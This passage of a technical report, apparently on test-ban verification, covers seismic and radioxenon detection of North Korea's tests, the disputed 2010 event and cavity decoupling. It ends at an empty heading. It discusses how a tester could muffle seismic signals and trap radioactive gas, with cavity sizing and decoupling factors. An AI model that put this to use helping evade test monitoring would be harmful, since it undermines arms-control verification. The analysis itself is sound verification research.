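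The magnitudes of such small events are uncertain, and the first aftershock, on 11 September 2016, is an extreme case. *Remote monitoring of weak aftershock activity with waveform cross correlation* (2016) gives it a magnitude of 2.1 and equates that with an explosion of no more than 10 to 20 tons. Five years later, Kitov and colleagues gave the same event a relative magnitude of 2.87, while the IDC's local magnitude was 1.8. The Research Council's formula for small explosions gives about 4.5 tons for a magnitude of 2.1 and about 26 tons for 2.87. A claim that matching can detect explosions of 10 tons at this site therefore depends heavily on which magnitude scale the researcher uses.

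Kitov and colleagues also used the aftershocks as templates to search older recordings, from January 2009 to September 2016. Earlier searches with explosions as templates had missed small earthquakes because earthquakes and explosions produce waveforms with different shapes. The new search found three events on 25 May 2014 and two in 2016. The strongest of the 2014 events had a relative magnitude of 2.91. None of the five were in the IDC's lists, which contained no event near the site before September 2016 apart from the nuclear tests.

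This is the clearest known example of the network missing events at the North Korean site. Kitov and colleagues interpret them as delayed collapses above the cavities left by the tests of 2013 and January 2016, because their signals closely resemble those of later aftershocks. If the strongest event of 2014 had been a tamped explosion, the Research Council's formula would put its yield at about 29 tons. Routine monitoring could therefore have missed an explosion of that size, even at a known test site with two sensitive arrays nearby. Seismologists found the signals in the archive only seven years later, using templates that did not exist in 2014.

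### Six detections in six tests

If the network detects each test with probability p, independently of the others, it detects all six with probability p⁶. The lowest value of p that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is the one for which six successes would happen only 5 percent of the time:

p⁶ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61

Six detections do not, on their own, rule out the possibility that the network misses more than a third of tests. A network with a 90 percent chance of detecting each test would detect all six only 53 percent of the time. Monitors would need 29 detections in a row to show with 95 percent confidence, from successes alone, that the detection probability is at least 90 percent, and 299 to show that it is at least 99 percent.

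Adding the four South Asian tests of 1998 barely changes the result. The prototype network detected three of them but found no signal from India's announced test of 13 May. If that test counts as a miss, the record is nine detections in ten tests, and the lower bound is still 0.61. If it is excluded because the explosion may not have happened as announced, the record is nine in nine, and the lower bound is 0.72.

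The formula also assumes that all the tests were equally hard to detect, but the five later North Korean explosions were so large that detecting them is almost no evidence that smaller ones would be detected. Only the 2006 test was around half a kiloton, and a single success gives a lower bound of only 0.05 on the probability of detecting explosions of that size.

All six explosions also happened at the same place, so the waves from each test followed almost the same paths to the same stations. The results therefore cannot show how well the network would perform in Iran or the South Atlantic. Supporting a claim about worldwide performance would require evidence from many regions, and there have been too few nuclear tests to provide it.

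Earthquakes provide evidence of how well seismic stations detect events of different sizes. By 2013 the IDC's database contained more than 450,000 seismic events, and seismologists had used such records to measure how often individual stations detect events of a given size from hundreds of different areas. The case for a detection threshold near magnitude 3.5 in much of the northern hemisphere depends mainly on these measurements and would be almost as strong without the North Korean tests.

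Unlike earthquakes, the explosions could show that a method developed largely with earthquakes also works for nuclear explosions at a site where the network had no previous experience. They also tested the whole organisation, from the stations and data links to the analysts in Vienna, under political pressure and with important equipment missing. Statistical models of background noise cannot show whether an institution will report on time in such conditions.

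North Korea announced all six tests, and there is no known evidence that it tried to hide their seismic signals. The count includes only announced tests, so six out of six is the detection rate for those tests alone. An undetected secret test would not appear in the record. Some researchers have argued that North Korea carried out a very small explosion in May 2010, but others dispute this. In their later search, Kitov and colleagues found no event at the site that year, but they could not rule out one too small for their method to detect.

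## Showing that an explosion was nuclear

The IMS detected all six North Korean tests, and seismic evidence pointed to an explosion rather than an earthquake each time. But a seismogram cannot show that an explosion was nuclear. That requires finding radioactive gas or particles from it, and the CTBTO promptly linked radioactive gas at its stations to only two of the tests.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

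An event's location and depth often show that it was probably not a nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion more than ten kilometres underground is very unlikely, so the IDC can screen out events that were clearly deeper. About 70 percent of earthquakes happen under the oceans. An explosion in the water would make a very loud sound, so analysts can usually treat an event there as an earthquake if the hydroacoustic stations record no such sound. On land, depth is often hard to measure, as the trial of 1995 and 1996 showed.

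Analysts compare body waves with surface waves in distant recordings. According to the National Academy of Sciences, a shallow earthquake produces surface waves six to eight times as large (0.8 to 0.9 magnitude units) as those of an explosion with equally strong body waves. Below about magnitude 4, however, the surface waves are usually too weak to measure at distant stations. North Korea's 2006 test, at magnitude 4.1, was just above this limit.

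For smaller events, analysts compare P-waves with S-waves at regional stations. Explosions produce strong P-waves and earthquakes produce strong S-waves, a difference that is usually clearest above three or four hertz. Analysts calculate the ratio of P-waves to S-waves at several frequencies and check whether it is closer to the ratios for past earthquakes or past explosions in the same region. By 2002 they had shown that this method worked down to magnitude 3 in many regions. A cautious version of it at the prototype data centre screened out more than 60 percent of events of magnitude 3.5 or above.

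These methods help explain the old rule that an event must be about half a magnitude unit larger to be identified than to be detected. Distant stations can detect an event from its P-wave alone, but identifying it also requires surface waves, which background noise easily hides when the event is small. Half a unit is a factor of about three in amplitude, and also in yield for small explosions at a fixed depth. A network that could detect a 100-ton explosion could therefore identify only explosions of about 300 tons or more.

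Regional stations narrow this gap. If three stations detect an event, at least one is probably close enough for analysts to measure the ratio. Auxiliary stations can then supply more data. The National Research Council expected the gap to persist in places such as the Middle East, where the rock weakens S-waves more than P-waves.

Chemical explosions are harder to distinguish from nuclear ones. Perhaps a few hundred a year reach magnitude 3. Mines normally fire many small charges in sequence, which spreads out the signal, and high-frequency recordings reveal this pattern. But a single large charge, buried deep enough to contain the debris, produces the same seismic signal as a small nuclear explosion.

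### Two small events near Novaya Zemlya

Identification can take far longer than detection. On 31 December 1992 an event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred near the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic. A tamped explosion of that magnitude in hard rock would have yielded only about 10 tons. Analysts needed several months to identify the event as an earthquake.

Another small event occurred on 16 August 1997, under the Kara Sea near the same site. By then Russia had signed the test-ban treaty, so a nuclear explosion would have been a serious breach of its commitments. Seismologists used waveform matching to find an aftershock. In 2002 the Academy described the event as an earthquake, but a seismological journal was still publishing an analysis of what it was that August.

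Earthquakes are rare around Novaya Zemlya, so any seismic event there attracts suspicion. It is also harder to identify, because seismologists have few local earthquakes to compare it with. The 1992 investigation improved their understanding of regional waves from the area, which would help with later events. But a delay of several months would be a serious problem for an on-site inspection, because some of the radioactive gases that inspectors look for decay within days or weeks.

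### Why proof requires radioactive material

Scientists agree that only radioactive material can prove an explosion was nuclear, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s 2009 Nuclear Test* (2010). In theory, a state could imitate a small nuclear test with chemical explosives. Geoffrey Forden of MIT calculated that a state could fill a room with 2,500 tons of TNT, enough to match the 2009 test, in two months with about four ten-ton lorry loads a day. He thought the West might not notice. Paul Richards, a seismologist at Columbia University, considered such a bluff technically possible but highly implausible. Several thousand tons would have had to explode at the same instant, and he thought the preparations would have attracted attention.

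The most useful evidence detectable at a distance is radioactive xenon, which forms when uranium or plutonium atoms split. Xenon is a noble gas and does not react with rock, so it can escape through cracks even when solid particles stay behind. Some may escape soon after the explosion (prompt venting), and more can seep out over weeks or months as falling air pressure draws gas from the ground.

The IMS measures four forms of radioactive xenon.

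| Form | Time for half to decay |
|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days |

After two weeks, about 16 percent of a given amount of xenon-133 is left, and the wind has diluted it. The Congressional Research Service therefore put the limit for long-range detection at about three weeks after a test.

Nuclear reactors also release xenon, especially those that make isotopes for medicine. The proportions of the different forms of xenon can help analysts tell a reactor from an explosion. Analysts also run weather models backwards from the station to trace where the air came from. This estimate covers a broad region, so they normally combine it with the seismic location. A few times a year, IMS stations record radioactive material that falls into the most suspicious category but comes from a civilian source.

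Argon-37, another radioactive gas, would be less ambiguous because it has virtually no civilian sources. It also lasts longer, with a half-life of 35 days. Inspectors would look for it at a suspected test site, but the IMS does not measure it.

### Xenon from the North Korean tests

National teams found the first radioactive evidence of the 2006 test. An American air sample taken two days after the explosion contained radioactive debris, and a Swedish team that flew to South Korea began collecting samples within three days and found xenon in all of them. The IMS had only one xenon station in the region, in Mongolia. The IMS detection came from Yellowknife, in northern Canada, two weeks after the test. The Yellowknife station recorded only xenon-133, so analysts could not compare isotopes. Instead, they ruled out known releases from nuclear facilities, including a Canadian reactor, and used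 a weather model to show that the gas could have come from North Korea.

In 2009 the IMS had many more working xenon stations near North Korea than in 2006, but none recorded xenon that analysts could attribute to the test. Assuming a yield of four kilotons and an immediate release, data centre staff calculated that if the explosion was nuclear, more than 99.9 percent of its xenon must have stayed underground. Greater depth is one possible explanation, since seismic estimates put the 2006 device at about 200 metres and the 2009 device at about 550. American intelligence said only that the explosion was "probably" nuclear.

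The 2013 test seemed to have left no radioactive trace either, until xenon-133 and xenon-131m reached IMS stations in Japan and Russia in April, about eight weeks after the explosion. *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues, 2014) concluded that the gas had probably come from the test, in more than one release. Each release contained about 1 to 10 percent of the xenon that a ten-kiloton explosion would produce. The measurements did not show whether the device had used uranium or plutonium. Weather modelling also allows for a second source region in East Asia, partly because civilian sources also emit xenon.

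According to a 2019 conference abstract, *radioxenon signals at IMS stations possibly associated with announced DPRK nuclear tests*, the CTBTO immediately reported associated xenon to its member states after the 2006 and 2013 tests. The evidence for the later tests is less clear. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues) uses weather models to investigate xenon that reached Japan seven weeks after the January 2016 test. *IMS radionuclide monitoring after the announced nuclear test of the DPRK* also uses weather models to examine the raised xenon levels that IMS stations recorded after the 2017 test.

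| Test | Radioactive evidence | Time after the test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Debris in American air samples; xenon in South Korea; xenon at one IMS station | 2 days; from 3 days; 2 weeks |
| May 2009 | None reported | – |
| February 2013 | Xenon at two IMS stations | About 8 weeks |
| January 2016 | Xenon at one IMS station, origin uncertain | 7 weeks |
| September 2016 | No detection promptly linked to the test | – |
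| September 2017 | Raised xenon at IMS stations, origin uncertain | Not given |

### How the xenon record compares with the estimates

Experience before 2006 suggested that many underground tests would leak radioactive material. The Academy cited Russian papers reporting leaks from every underground test at Novaya Zemlya and about half of those at Semipalatinsk. In 2012 the Research Council judged that prompt venting might release detectable xenon in at least half of underground tests near one kiloton or larger, even with experienced testers.

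The Council also published a much higher figure from the CTBTO, which calculated that a network of 39 xenon stations would have, on average worldwide, an 88 percent chance of detecting a one-kiloton underground explosion within 14 days. The calculation assumed that 10 percent of the xenon escaped immediately. The data centre's staff estimated that less than 0.1 percent escaped immediately after the 2009 test.

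Six tests, two of them with linked detections, are a small sample. At the confidence level used earlier for the seismic record, they are compatible with any detection probability between about 6 and 73 percent. The 88 percent figure is above this range, but that does not make the calculation wrong, because it assumes a large leak. The figure is therefore not the chance of confirming a nuclear test.

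The Council's estimate of at least half is within the range, but the record since 2012 offers it little support. The CTBTO did not promptly link xenon from early venting to any of the four tests since then. If each test had an even chance of producing such a detection, the chance of getting none would be about 6 percent. The 2013 detection, however, came long after the three-week limit suggested in 2010. That limit made too little allowance for gas that stays underground for weeks and then escapes in a large release.

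Xenon from civilian sources could make such detections harder. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* (2015) warned that a medical-isotope reactor planned for Busan, South Korea, would probably have hidden the 2013 signal if it had been running then.

### The alleged test of May 2010

In 2009 monitoring stations recorded a clear seismic signal but detected no xenon. In May 2010 they detected xenon and other radioactive material, but no one had reported a seismic signal. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish atmospheric scientist, argued that North Korea had tested in secret. Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* reported his initial conclusion that there had been two explosions, in April and May, of 50 to 200 tons each.

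De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, concentrated on a test on 11 May and relied on three main pieces of evidence:

- **Xenon in South Korea.** On 13 May a station near the border recorded about four times as much radioactivity from xenon-135 as from xenon-133. This ratio halves roughly every ten hours, so a few days earlier it would have been some hundred times higher. A typical power reactor produces a ratio of only 0.3 to 0.5.
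- **Barium in Japan.** A station on Okinawa detected barium-140, which forms from xenon-140. Half of any xenon-140 decays in less than 14 seconds, so the gas must have reached the air almost immediately. De Geer took this as a sign of an explosion, because the stations found none of the iodine that he would have expected from a reactor accident.
- **The age of the barium.** Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so the proportion of the two shows how much time has passed. De Geer dated the release to between the start of 10 May and the end of 11 May.

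The air had passed over North Korea a few days before it reached the stations. Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, used a weather model to examine possible origins. Later work on the radioactive evidence identified 11 May as the likely date.

Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, then searched recordings from Mudanjiang in China for an explosion on the five days De Geer had proposed. They used earlier North Korean tests as templates, found nothing, and concluded that no tamped explosion larger than about one ton had taken place near the test site on those days. That limit is one-fiftieth of the lowest yield in De Geer's initial estimate. It is also far below the network's usual threshold, because the researchers knew which days to search and had suitable templates.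 Richards told State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site, that "you could start a war" with a false alarm.

In 2015 the seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a tiny event on 12 May 2010, about nine minutes after the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. They placed it less than a kilometre from earlier nuclear tests and identified it as a nuclear explosion of about 2.9 tons. This seemed to support De Geer, but it also weakened part of his case. He had cited North Korea's announcement of a success with nuclear fusion as evidence, and 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) pointed out that the first media report of the announcement came more than seven hours before the event. Satellite images of the site were inconclusive.

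Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, obtained more recordings and concluded that the event resembled a small natural earthquake. They used 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions recorded at Mudanjiang to find which P-to-S ratios best separated the two groups, then applied the result to recordings from other stations in north-eastern China. The known nuclear tests looked like explosions at those stations, but the 2010 event looked like an earthquake at frequencies between 6 and 12 hertz. It was probably 4 to 10 kilometres from the 2009 test. Its magnitude was about 1.5, so its signal was some 300 times weaker than that of the 2006 test.

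This analysis used far more data than Zhang and Wen, who compared the event with two nuclear tests and three earthquakes at a single station. Its main weakness is that Mudanjiang had no usable recording of the event, because another signal obscured it. The researchers therefore had to assume that a rule developed at one station would work at others nearby.

If the event was an earthquake, no known seismic signal of a test in May 2010 remains. But an earthquake does not explain the barium and xenon, and the seismic limit of one ton does not apply to an explosion muffled in a cavity. De Geer still defended his case in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015). An on-site inspection might have settled the matter, but no one could require North Korea to accept one.

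### Separate probabilities for detection and proof

"Detection probability" could mean the chance that seismic stations record a test, that analysts identify it as an explosion, or that someone finds radioactive proof that it was nuclear. Seismic detection of six North Korean tests cannot make up for the missing xenon detections, because seismic records can identify an explosion without proving that it was nuclear.

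Suppose that seismic stations have a 90 percent chance of detecting a certain test and xenon stations a 50 percent chance, and that the two are independent. The chance that at least one layer detects it is:

1 − (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.95

The chance that both do is:

0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

The same system therefore has a 95 percent chance of detecting the test but only a 45 percent chance of detecting both a seismic signal and xenon. Analysts would still have to identify the event as an explosion and trace the xenon to it, so the chance of a convincing case would be even lower. The calculation also assumes that the two detections are independent, which may not be true. For example, a very small explosion produces both weaker seismic waves and less xenon.

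A state might therefore accept that others will detect its test and try only to keep the radioactive gas underground. If North Korea had denied the 2009 test instead of announcing it, other governments would have had strong seismic evidence of an explosion but, as far as is publicly known, no physical evidence that it was nuclear.

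## How an underground cavity muffles an explosion

A state that wanted to test in secret could try to weaken the seismic waves as well as trap the radioactive gas. The best-known method is cavity decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in an underground cavity. Experts usually say this makes the seismic signal up to 70 times smaller. That figure comes from a single 0.38-kiloton American nuclear test in 1966. North Korea's tests do not help to check it, because apparently none of them were muffled.

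### Gas pressure and the response of the rock

In a tamped explosion, the energy melts and crushes the surrounding rock, opens a new cavity and drives a strong shock outwards. In a large air-filled cavity, almost all of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas. For a one-kiloton explosion in a cavity about 25 metres in radius, the National Academy of Sciences put the pressure on the wall at about 150 atmospheres, and the National Research Council later put it at about 100. A tamped explosion exerts far higher pressures on the rock next to it.

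The size of the seismic signal depends on how the rock responds to this push. Under moderate pressure, rock behaves elastically, so it deforms slightly and then returns to its original shape. Under greater pressure, it cracks or flows and stays deformed, and the damage spreads well beyond the wall. The explosion then sets a much larger mass of rock in motion and produces stronger waves.

Seismologists call an explosion fully decoupled if the rock around the cavity stays within its elastic limit. Some signal remains, because the wall still moves. But once the rock responds elastically, enlarging the cavity no longer helps. The strength of the low-frequency signal is then proportional to the gas pressure, p, times the volume of the cavity, V, while the pressure is proportional to the yield, Y, divided by the volume:

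signal ∝ p × V and p ∝ Y/V, so signal ∝ Y

A larger cavity lowers the pressure, but that pressure acts on a larger wall, and the two effects cancel out.

The same relation means that a larger explosion needs a larger cavity. Ten times the yield needs ten times the volume to keep the pressure constant. The radius of a spherical cavity would then slightly more than double, and its wall area would increase almost fivefold.

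If the yield is too large for the cavity, the explosion is only partially decoupled, or "overdriven". Its signal is smaller than that of a tamped explosion, but by less than the full decoupling factor.

### The theory of 1959 and the first experiments

American officials were already considering concealment in 1958. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists the contents of a government working group's report on a test ban, including an appendix by the physicists Harold Brown and Hans Bethe on concealing and detecting underground tests. Cavity decoupling dates from 1959, when the United States presented it to Britain and the Soviet Union during test-ban negotiations.

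The theory came from the physicist Albert Latter. A rule named after him, the Latter criterion, limits the gas pressure in a cavity to half the pressure from the overlying rock. The weight of the overlying rock compresses the rock around the cavity, while the gas inside pushes outwards. Rock is strong under compression but weak under tension, so the gas must not push hard enough to put the surrounding rock under tension.

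Early estimates of the decoupling factor varied widely. *Use of Large Cavities to Reduce Seismic Waves from Underground Explosions* compares a calculated 1.7-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity with the recorded signal of the Rainier test, which had the same yield, and arrives at a factor of about 300. The factor depends on the tamped explosion used for comparison. Rainier took place in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, so this figure combines the effect of the cavity with the difference between tuff and salt.

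The first experiments, called Cowboy, began in 1959 in a salt mine near Winnfield, Louisiana. *Seismic Decoupling for Explosions in Spherical Underground Cavities* (Allen and Adams, 1961) describes pairs of chemical explosions of equal size, one in a spherical cavity and the other tamped. The charges weighed between 9 and about 900 kilograms, and the two cavities had radii of 1.8 and 4.6 metres. Surface instruments recorded the explosions from up to 100 kilometres away.

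Latter's theory predicted that a cavity would muffle an explosion by a factor of 130, and Allen and Adams measured a factor of more than 100 when the pressure in the cavity was low. This was good early support for the theory, but the largest charge was about a thousand times smaller than a one-kiloton explosion.

### Salmon and Sterling

The only nearly complete test of decoupling with a nuclear device took place in the Tatum salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. A salt dome is a large mass of rock salt that has risen through the layers above it. In 1964 the United States detonated Salmon, a tamped 5.3-kiloton device, in the dome. The explosion left a roughly spherical cavity with a radius of about 17 metres. In 1966 the United States detonated Sterling, a 0.38-kiloton device, inside that cavity.

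*Seismic measurements of explosions in the Tatum Salt Dome, Mississippi* (1967) compares Sterling's signal with those of two tamped explosions, Salmon and a chemical charge of about two tons in a nearby drill hole. All three explosions were in the same salt dome, so differences in the rock and in the path of the waves had little effect on the result. But neither tamped explosion had the same yield as Sterling. Salmon's was 14 times as large, so seismologists had to scale down its signal before they could calculate the effect of the cavity.

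The test gave a decoupling factor of 72, plus or minus 8. A computer calculation just before the test had predicted about 125. The uncertainty covers only the measurement of this one explosion and doesn't include variation between explosions, because no one has repeated the experiment.

Seismologists later disagreed about whether 70 was close to the maximum. The original analysis, published in 1968, suggested that the cavity had been badly overdriven, in which case a larger one would have muffled the explosion more. Denny and Goodman (1990) reanalyzed the records in *A case study of the seismic source function* and found instead that the explosion was nearly fully decoupled, even though Sterling's yield was 1.8 times the limit set by Latter's criterion. They concluded that no larger cavity would raise the factor much above 70.

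*Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt* (1994), based on computer simulations at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, estimates instead that a large enough cavity might achieve a factor of nearly 200. The factor would fall to about 50 at half that radius and to less than 3 at a quarter of it. The National Research Council agreed with Denny and Goodman and judged that some calculations for salt had overestimated full decoupling. No nuclear explosion in a proportionally larger cavity has tested either view.

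The National Research Council says a 70-kiloton explosion cannot be fully decoupled, so it rejects the claim, sometimes drawn from Sterling, that such a test could be made to look like a one-kiloton test. Experts generally consider decoupling impractical above 10 kilotons.

### The Soviet test at Azgir

The Soviet Union carried out a larger experiment at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* dates its two explosions to 22 December 1971 and 29 March 1976. The first, a tamped explosion of 64 kilotons, left a cavity with a mean radius of 37 metres in a salt dome. The second, of 8 to 10 kilotons, took place inside that cavity. According to the National Academy of Sciences, the cavity was large enough to fully decouple only about 3 kilotons, so the second explosion was much too large to be fully decoupled.

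The decoupling factor follows from the two magnitudes, 6.06 and 4.06. The second signal was therefore 100 times smaller, partly just because of its lower yield. At the same depth, amplitude is roughly proportional to yield, so even a tamped explosion of 8 to 10 kilotons would have produced a signal 6.4 to 8 times smaller than the first. The cavity accounts for the rest:

100/8 = 12.5 and 100/6.4 ≈ 15.6

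This agrees with the National Research Council's factor of 12 to 15. The Semipalatinsk formula, with its slope of 0.75, would give a factor of 21 to 25, but it is less suitable for comparing two explosions at the same depth.

Azgir also tested the computer models, which overestimated the muffling. The National Research Council examined two sets of calculations, one of them from the Livermore work of 1994, that had been adjusted to reproduce Sterling's factor of 72. For Azgir, these calculations gave a factor of 50 to 65, about four times the value observed at distant stations. Measurements within 110 kilometres of the explosion were much less certain, but they also gave factors well below the calculated ones. The 1994 paper, however, describes its simulations as in good agreement with the Russian data.

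The Council thought the modellers had probably assumed the wrong properties for the salt. Laboratory samples may not represent the salt around a real cavity, especially if an earlier nuclear explosion has shocked that salt. In 1993 two of the modellers had subtitled a paper "Simulation is easy. Prediction is difficult!"

Azgir also shows that a muffled explosion can still be easy to detect. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the 1976 explosion, and news reports at the time said analysts had promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test. Kitov (2026) claims in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that decoupling hid the explosion from seismologists outside the Soviet Union, but both Academies reports contradict this.

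The National Research Council knew of only one other nuclear explosion that might have been substantially decoupled.

| Explosion | Yield | Cavity | Rock | Decoupling factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, United States, 1966 | 0.38 kt | 17-metre radius | Salt | 72 ± 8 |
| Azgir, Soviet Union, 1976 | 8–10 kt | 37-metre mean radius | Salt | 12–15 |
| Mill Yard, United States, 1985 | Small | Hemisphere, 11-metre radius | Soft rock | Uncertain |

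Two more American explosions, in cavities the same size as Mill Yard's, may have been slightly decoupled. The National Research Council called this evidence "very meager", considering that governments had for fifty years treated decoupling as a main obstacle to verifying a test ban. During the decades of nuclear testing, the United States did not consider such experiments important enough to fund, except at very small yields. In 2012 the Council found little new technical information on decoupling since the Academy's report ten years earlier.

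Sterling is the only evidence that a cavity can muffle a nuclear explosion by a factor of about 70, and it was in salt and well below one kiloton. No nuclear explosion has tested full decoupling at one kiloton or more, or any decoupling in hard rock.

### A one-kiloton example

Suppose that a tester fully decouples a one-kiloton explosion by a factor of 70. According to the Semipalatinsk formula, mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, the same device would register at magnitude 4.45 if tamped. The decoupling factor describes how much smaller the signal is, so the correct calculation divides the amplitude by 70:

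4.45 − log₁₀ 70 = 4.45 − 1.85 = 2.60

A common shortcut divides the yield by 70 instead and treats the explosion as a tamped one of about 14 tons:

4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(1/70) = 4.45 − 1.38 = 3.07

The two answers differ by 0.46 magnitude units, or a factor of 2.9 in amplitude. In a region with a detection threshold of 3.0, the shortcut predicts the network would probably detect the explosion, while the correct calculation predicts it would probably miss it.

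The difference arises because, with a slope of 0.75, dividing the yield by 70 reduces the amplitude by a factor of only about 24. With the Academy's fixed-depth formula, mb = 4.4 + log₁₀ Y, the slope is 1 and both calculations give the same result.

| One-kiloton explosion | Semipalatinsk formula, slope 0.75 | Fixed-depth formula, slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tamped | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Signal divided by 70 | 2.60 | 2.55 |
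| Yield divided by 70 | 3.07 | 2.55 |

The National Research Council uses the shortcut when it compares a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion with a tamped one of about 15 tons, which is consistent with the slope of 1 it chose for small explosions. From the Azgir data, it calculates magnitudes of 2.4 for a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion and 3.4 for a ten-kiloton one, which also imply a slope of 1. These magnitudes are slightly lower than the fixed-depth formula gives, partly because the Azgir explosions were unusually deep.

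The same caution applies when an analyst converts a weak signal into a yield. With the Semipalatinsk formula, a magnitude of 2.60 corresponds to a tamped explosion of 3.5 tons. A one-kiloton explosion muffled to that magnitude would appear almost 300 times smaller than it was.

The choice of decoupling factor matters even more than the choice of formula. The next table applies several factors to the same explosion, using the Semipalatinsk formula.

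| Decoupling factor | Basis | Magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Low value from chemical explosions in elongated cavities | 3.75 |
| 15 | Azgir, heavily overdriven | 3.27 |
| 40 | Highest value from chemical explosions in hard rock | 2.85 |
| 70 | Sterling | 2.60 |
| 200 | Simulated maximum in salt | 2.15 |

The results span 1.6 magnitude units, a fortyfold range in amplitude. By comparison, published estimates of the network's detection threshold in the northern continents mostly differ by less than one unit. Estimates of how well the network can detect muffled tests are therefore much less certain than estimates for tamped tests, even if seismologists know exactly how sensitive the stations are.

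### Why the effect weakens at high frequencies

A factor of 70 applies only to the low-frequency part of the signal. The waves from an explosion are about equally strong at all frequencies up to a point called the corner frequency, and weaker above it. The corner frequency is lower when the explosion sets a larger region of rock in motion. A tamped explosion damages rock over a wide area, whereas the source of a decoupled explosion is not much larger than its cavity, so the decoupled explosion has a higher corner frequency.

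In calculations reproduced by the National Research Council, a ten-kiloton explosion has a corner frequency of 2 hertz if tamped and 12.5 hertz if fully decoupled. Between these two frequencies, the tamped signal weakens as frequency rises while the decoupled signal stays at full strength, so the ratio between them shrinks. This ratio, the decoupling factor, falls from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 hertz. For a one-kiloton explosion, it falls to 30 at about 15 hertz and to 10 at about 25 hertz.

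The factor is smaller at high frequencies because the tamped explosion used for comparison becomes weaker, not because the muffled explosion becomes louder. High frequencies help monitors only where background noise at those frequencies is low and the rock carries them well. According to the Council, stations often record waves of up to 20 hertz from most of Russia, from the areas around the Chinese and Indian test sites, and from all of North Korea. Stations thousands of kilometres away rely on much lower frequencies, at which the factor stays close to its maximum.

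For years, Sterling's corner frequency was wrongly thought to be near 10 hertz, a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* attributes the discrepancy to the original analysis not properly accounting for noise in the seismic data. According to the Council, the corrected value is about 35 hertz for Sterling, which corresponds to 25 hertz for a one-kiloton explosion. This is much closer to the theory and means that muffled explosions produce more high-frequency waves than the first analysis suggested.

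### What chemical explosions can show

Chemical explosions are easier to repeat than nuclear ones, so they provide most of the data outside salt. The National Academy of Sciences described factors of 10 to 30 as typical. Ten years later, the National Research Council gave a range of about 20 to 40 for hard rock, based on charges weighing between a few pounds and about ten tons. Chemical explosions had reached a factor of 70 only in salt.

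Kitov gives a factor of around 5 to 10 for elongated cavities similar to tunnels. He cites a 1997 analysis he co-authored of 12 Soviet chemical explosions in limestone in Kyrgyzstan. It covered both spherical and cylindrical cavities and found factors as high as 25. It also found that the shape of the cavity made little difference at low frequencies, and the Academy reached a similar conclusion about small chemical explosions. The values of 5 to 10 may therefore reflect the size of the charges relative to the cavities more than the cavities' shape.

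These results are difficult to convert into decoupling factors for nuclear explosions, because a chemical charge turns into a large mass of hot gas, while a nuclear device releases the same energy from very little material. In the Livermore simulations, a chemical explosion in a moderately large salt cavity had a decoupling factor a quarter of that for a nuclear explosion of the same energy. If the same ratio held in hard rock, a chemical factor of 10 would correspond to a nuclear factor of 40.

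The Council recommended that monitors assume a maximum factor of 40 in hard rock. This is the top of the range for chemical explosions, with no increase to allow for how nuclear explosions differ. The Livermore result suggests that 40 could be too low. But hard rock contains cracks and faults, and blocks of rock may shift along them instead of responding elastically, which would make decoupling less effective. The Council thought the usual computer models could not simulate this movement, and no nuclear test in hard rock has settled the question.

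### The Nevada experiment of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, set off a chemical explosion in a tunnel at its Nevada test site. The main aim was to improve the United States' ability to detect decoupled explosions (NNSA, 2026). The United States accuses China of carrying out a decoupled test in June 2020. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability*).

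The researchers measured ground motion, low-frequency sound and electromagnetic signals. They also added radioactive tracers to the explosion and took samples to track how gas spread. The tracers are useful because decoupling weakens the seismic waves but does not reduce the amount of radioactive gas a nuclear explosion creates. NNSA plans to use the data to check its computer models and improve its detection software.

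The explosion appears to belong to the Physics Experiment 1 series, which has used the same tunnel. According to *Explosive evidence* (Arena, 2025), the series has seven experiments, none using nuclear weapons material. The plan includes three underground chemical explosions: one tamped, one partially decoupled and one fully decoupled. The tamped explosion took place on 18 October 2023 and was equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). Researchers can use it as a reference for decoupled explosions in similar rock, much as they used Salmon for Sterling.

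NNSA's announcement called the experiment a success but gave no yield, seismic measurements or decoupling factor. In a later speech in Washington, reported in Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, the NNSA official Matthew Napoli said the experiment had produced an "incredible" amount of data on how to detect and classify secret underground tests. He described a very large explosive charge in a very large cavity, but the article gives no measurements either. If NNSA publishes the recordings, other seismologists could calculate a decoupling factor for chemical explosions in this rock and compare it with the models' predictions. They would still have to estimate how a nuclear explosion in the same cavity would differ.

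## Whether a muffled test could go unnoticed

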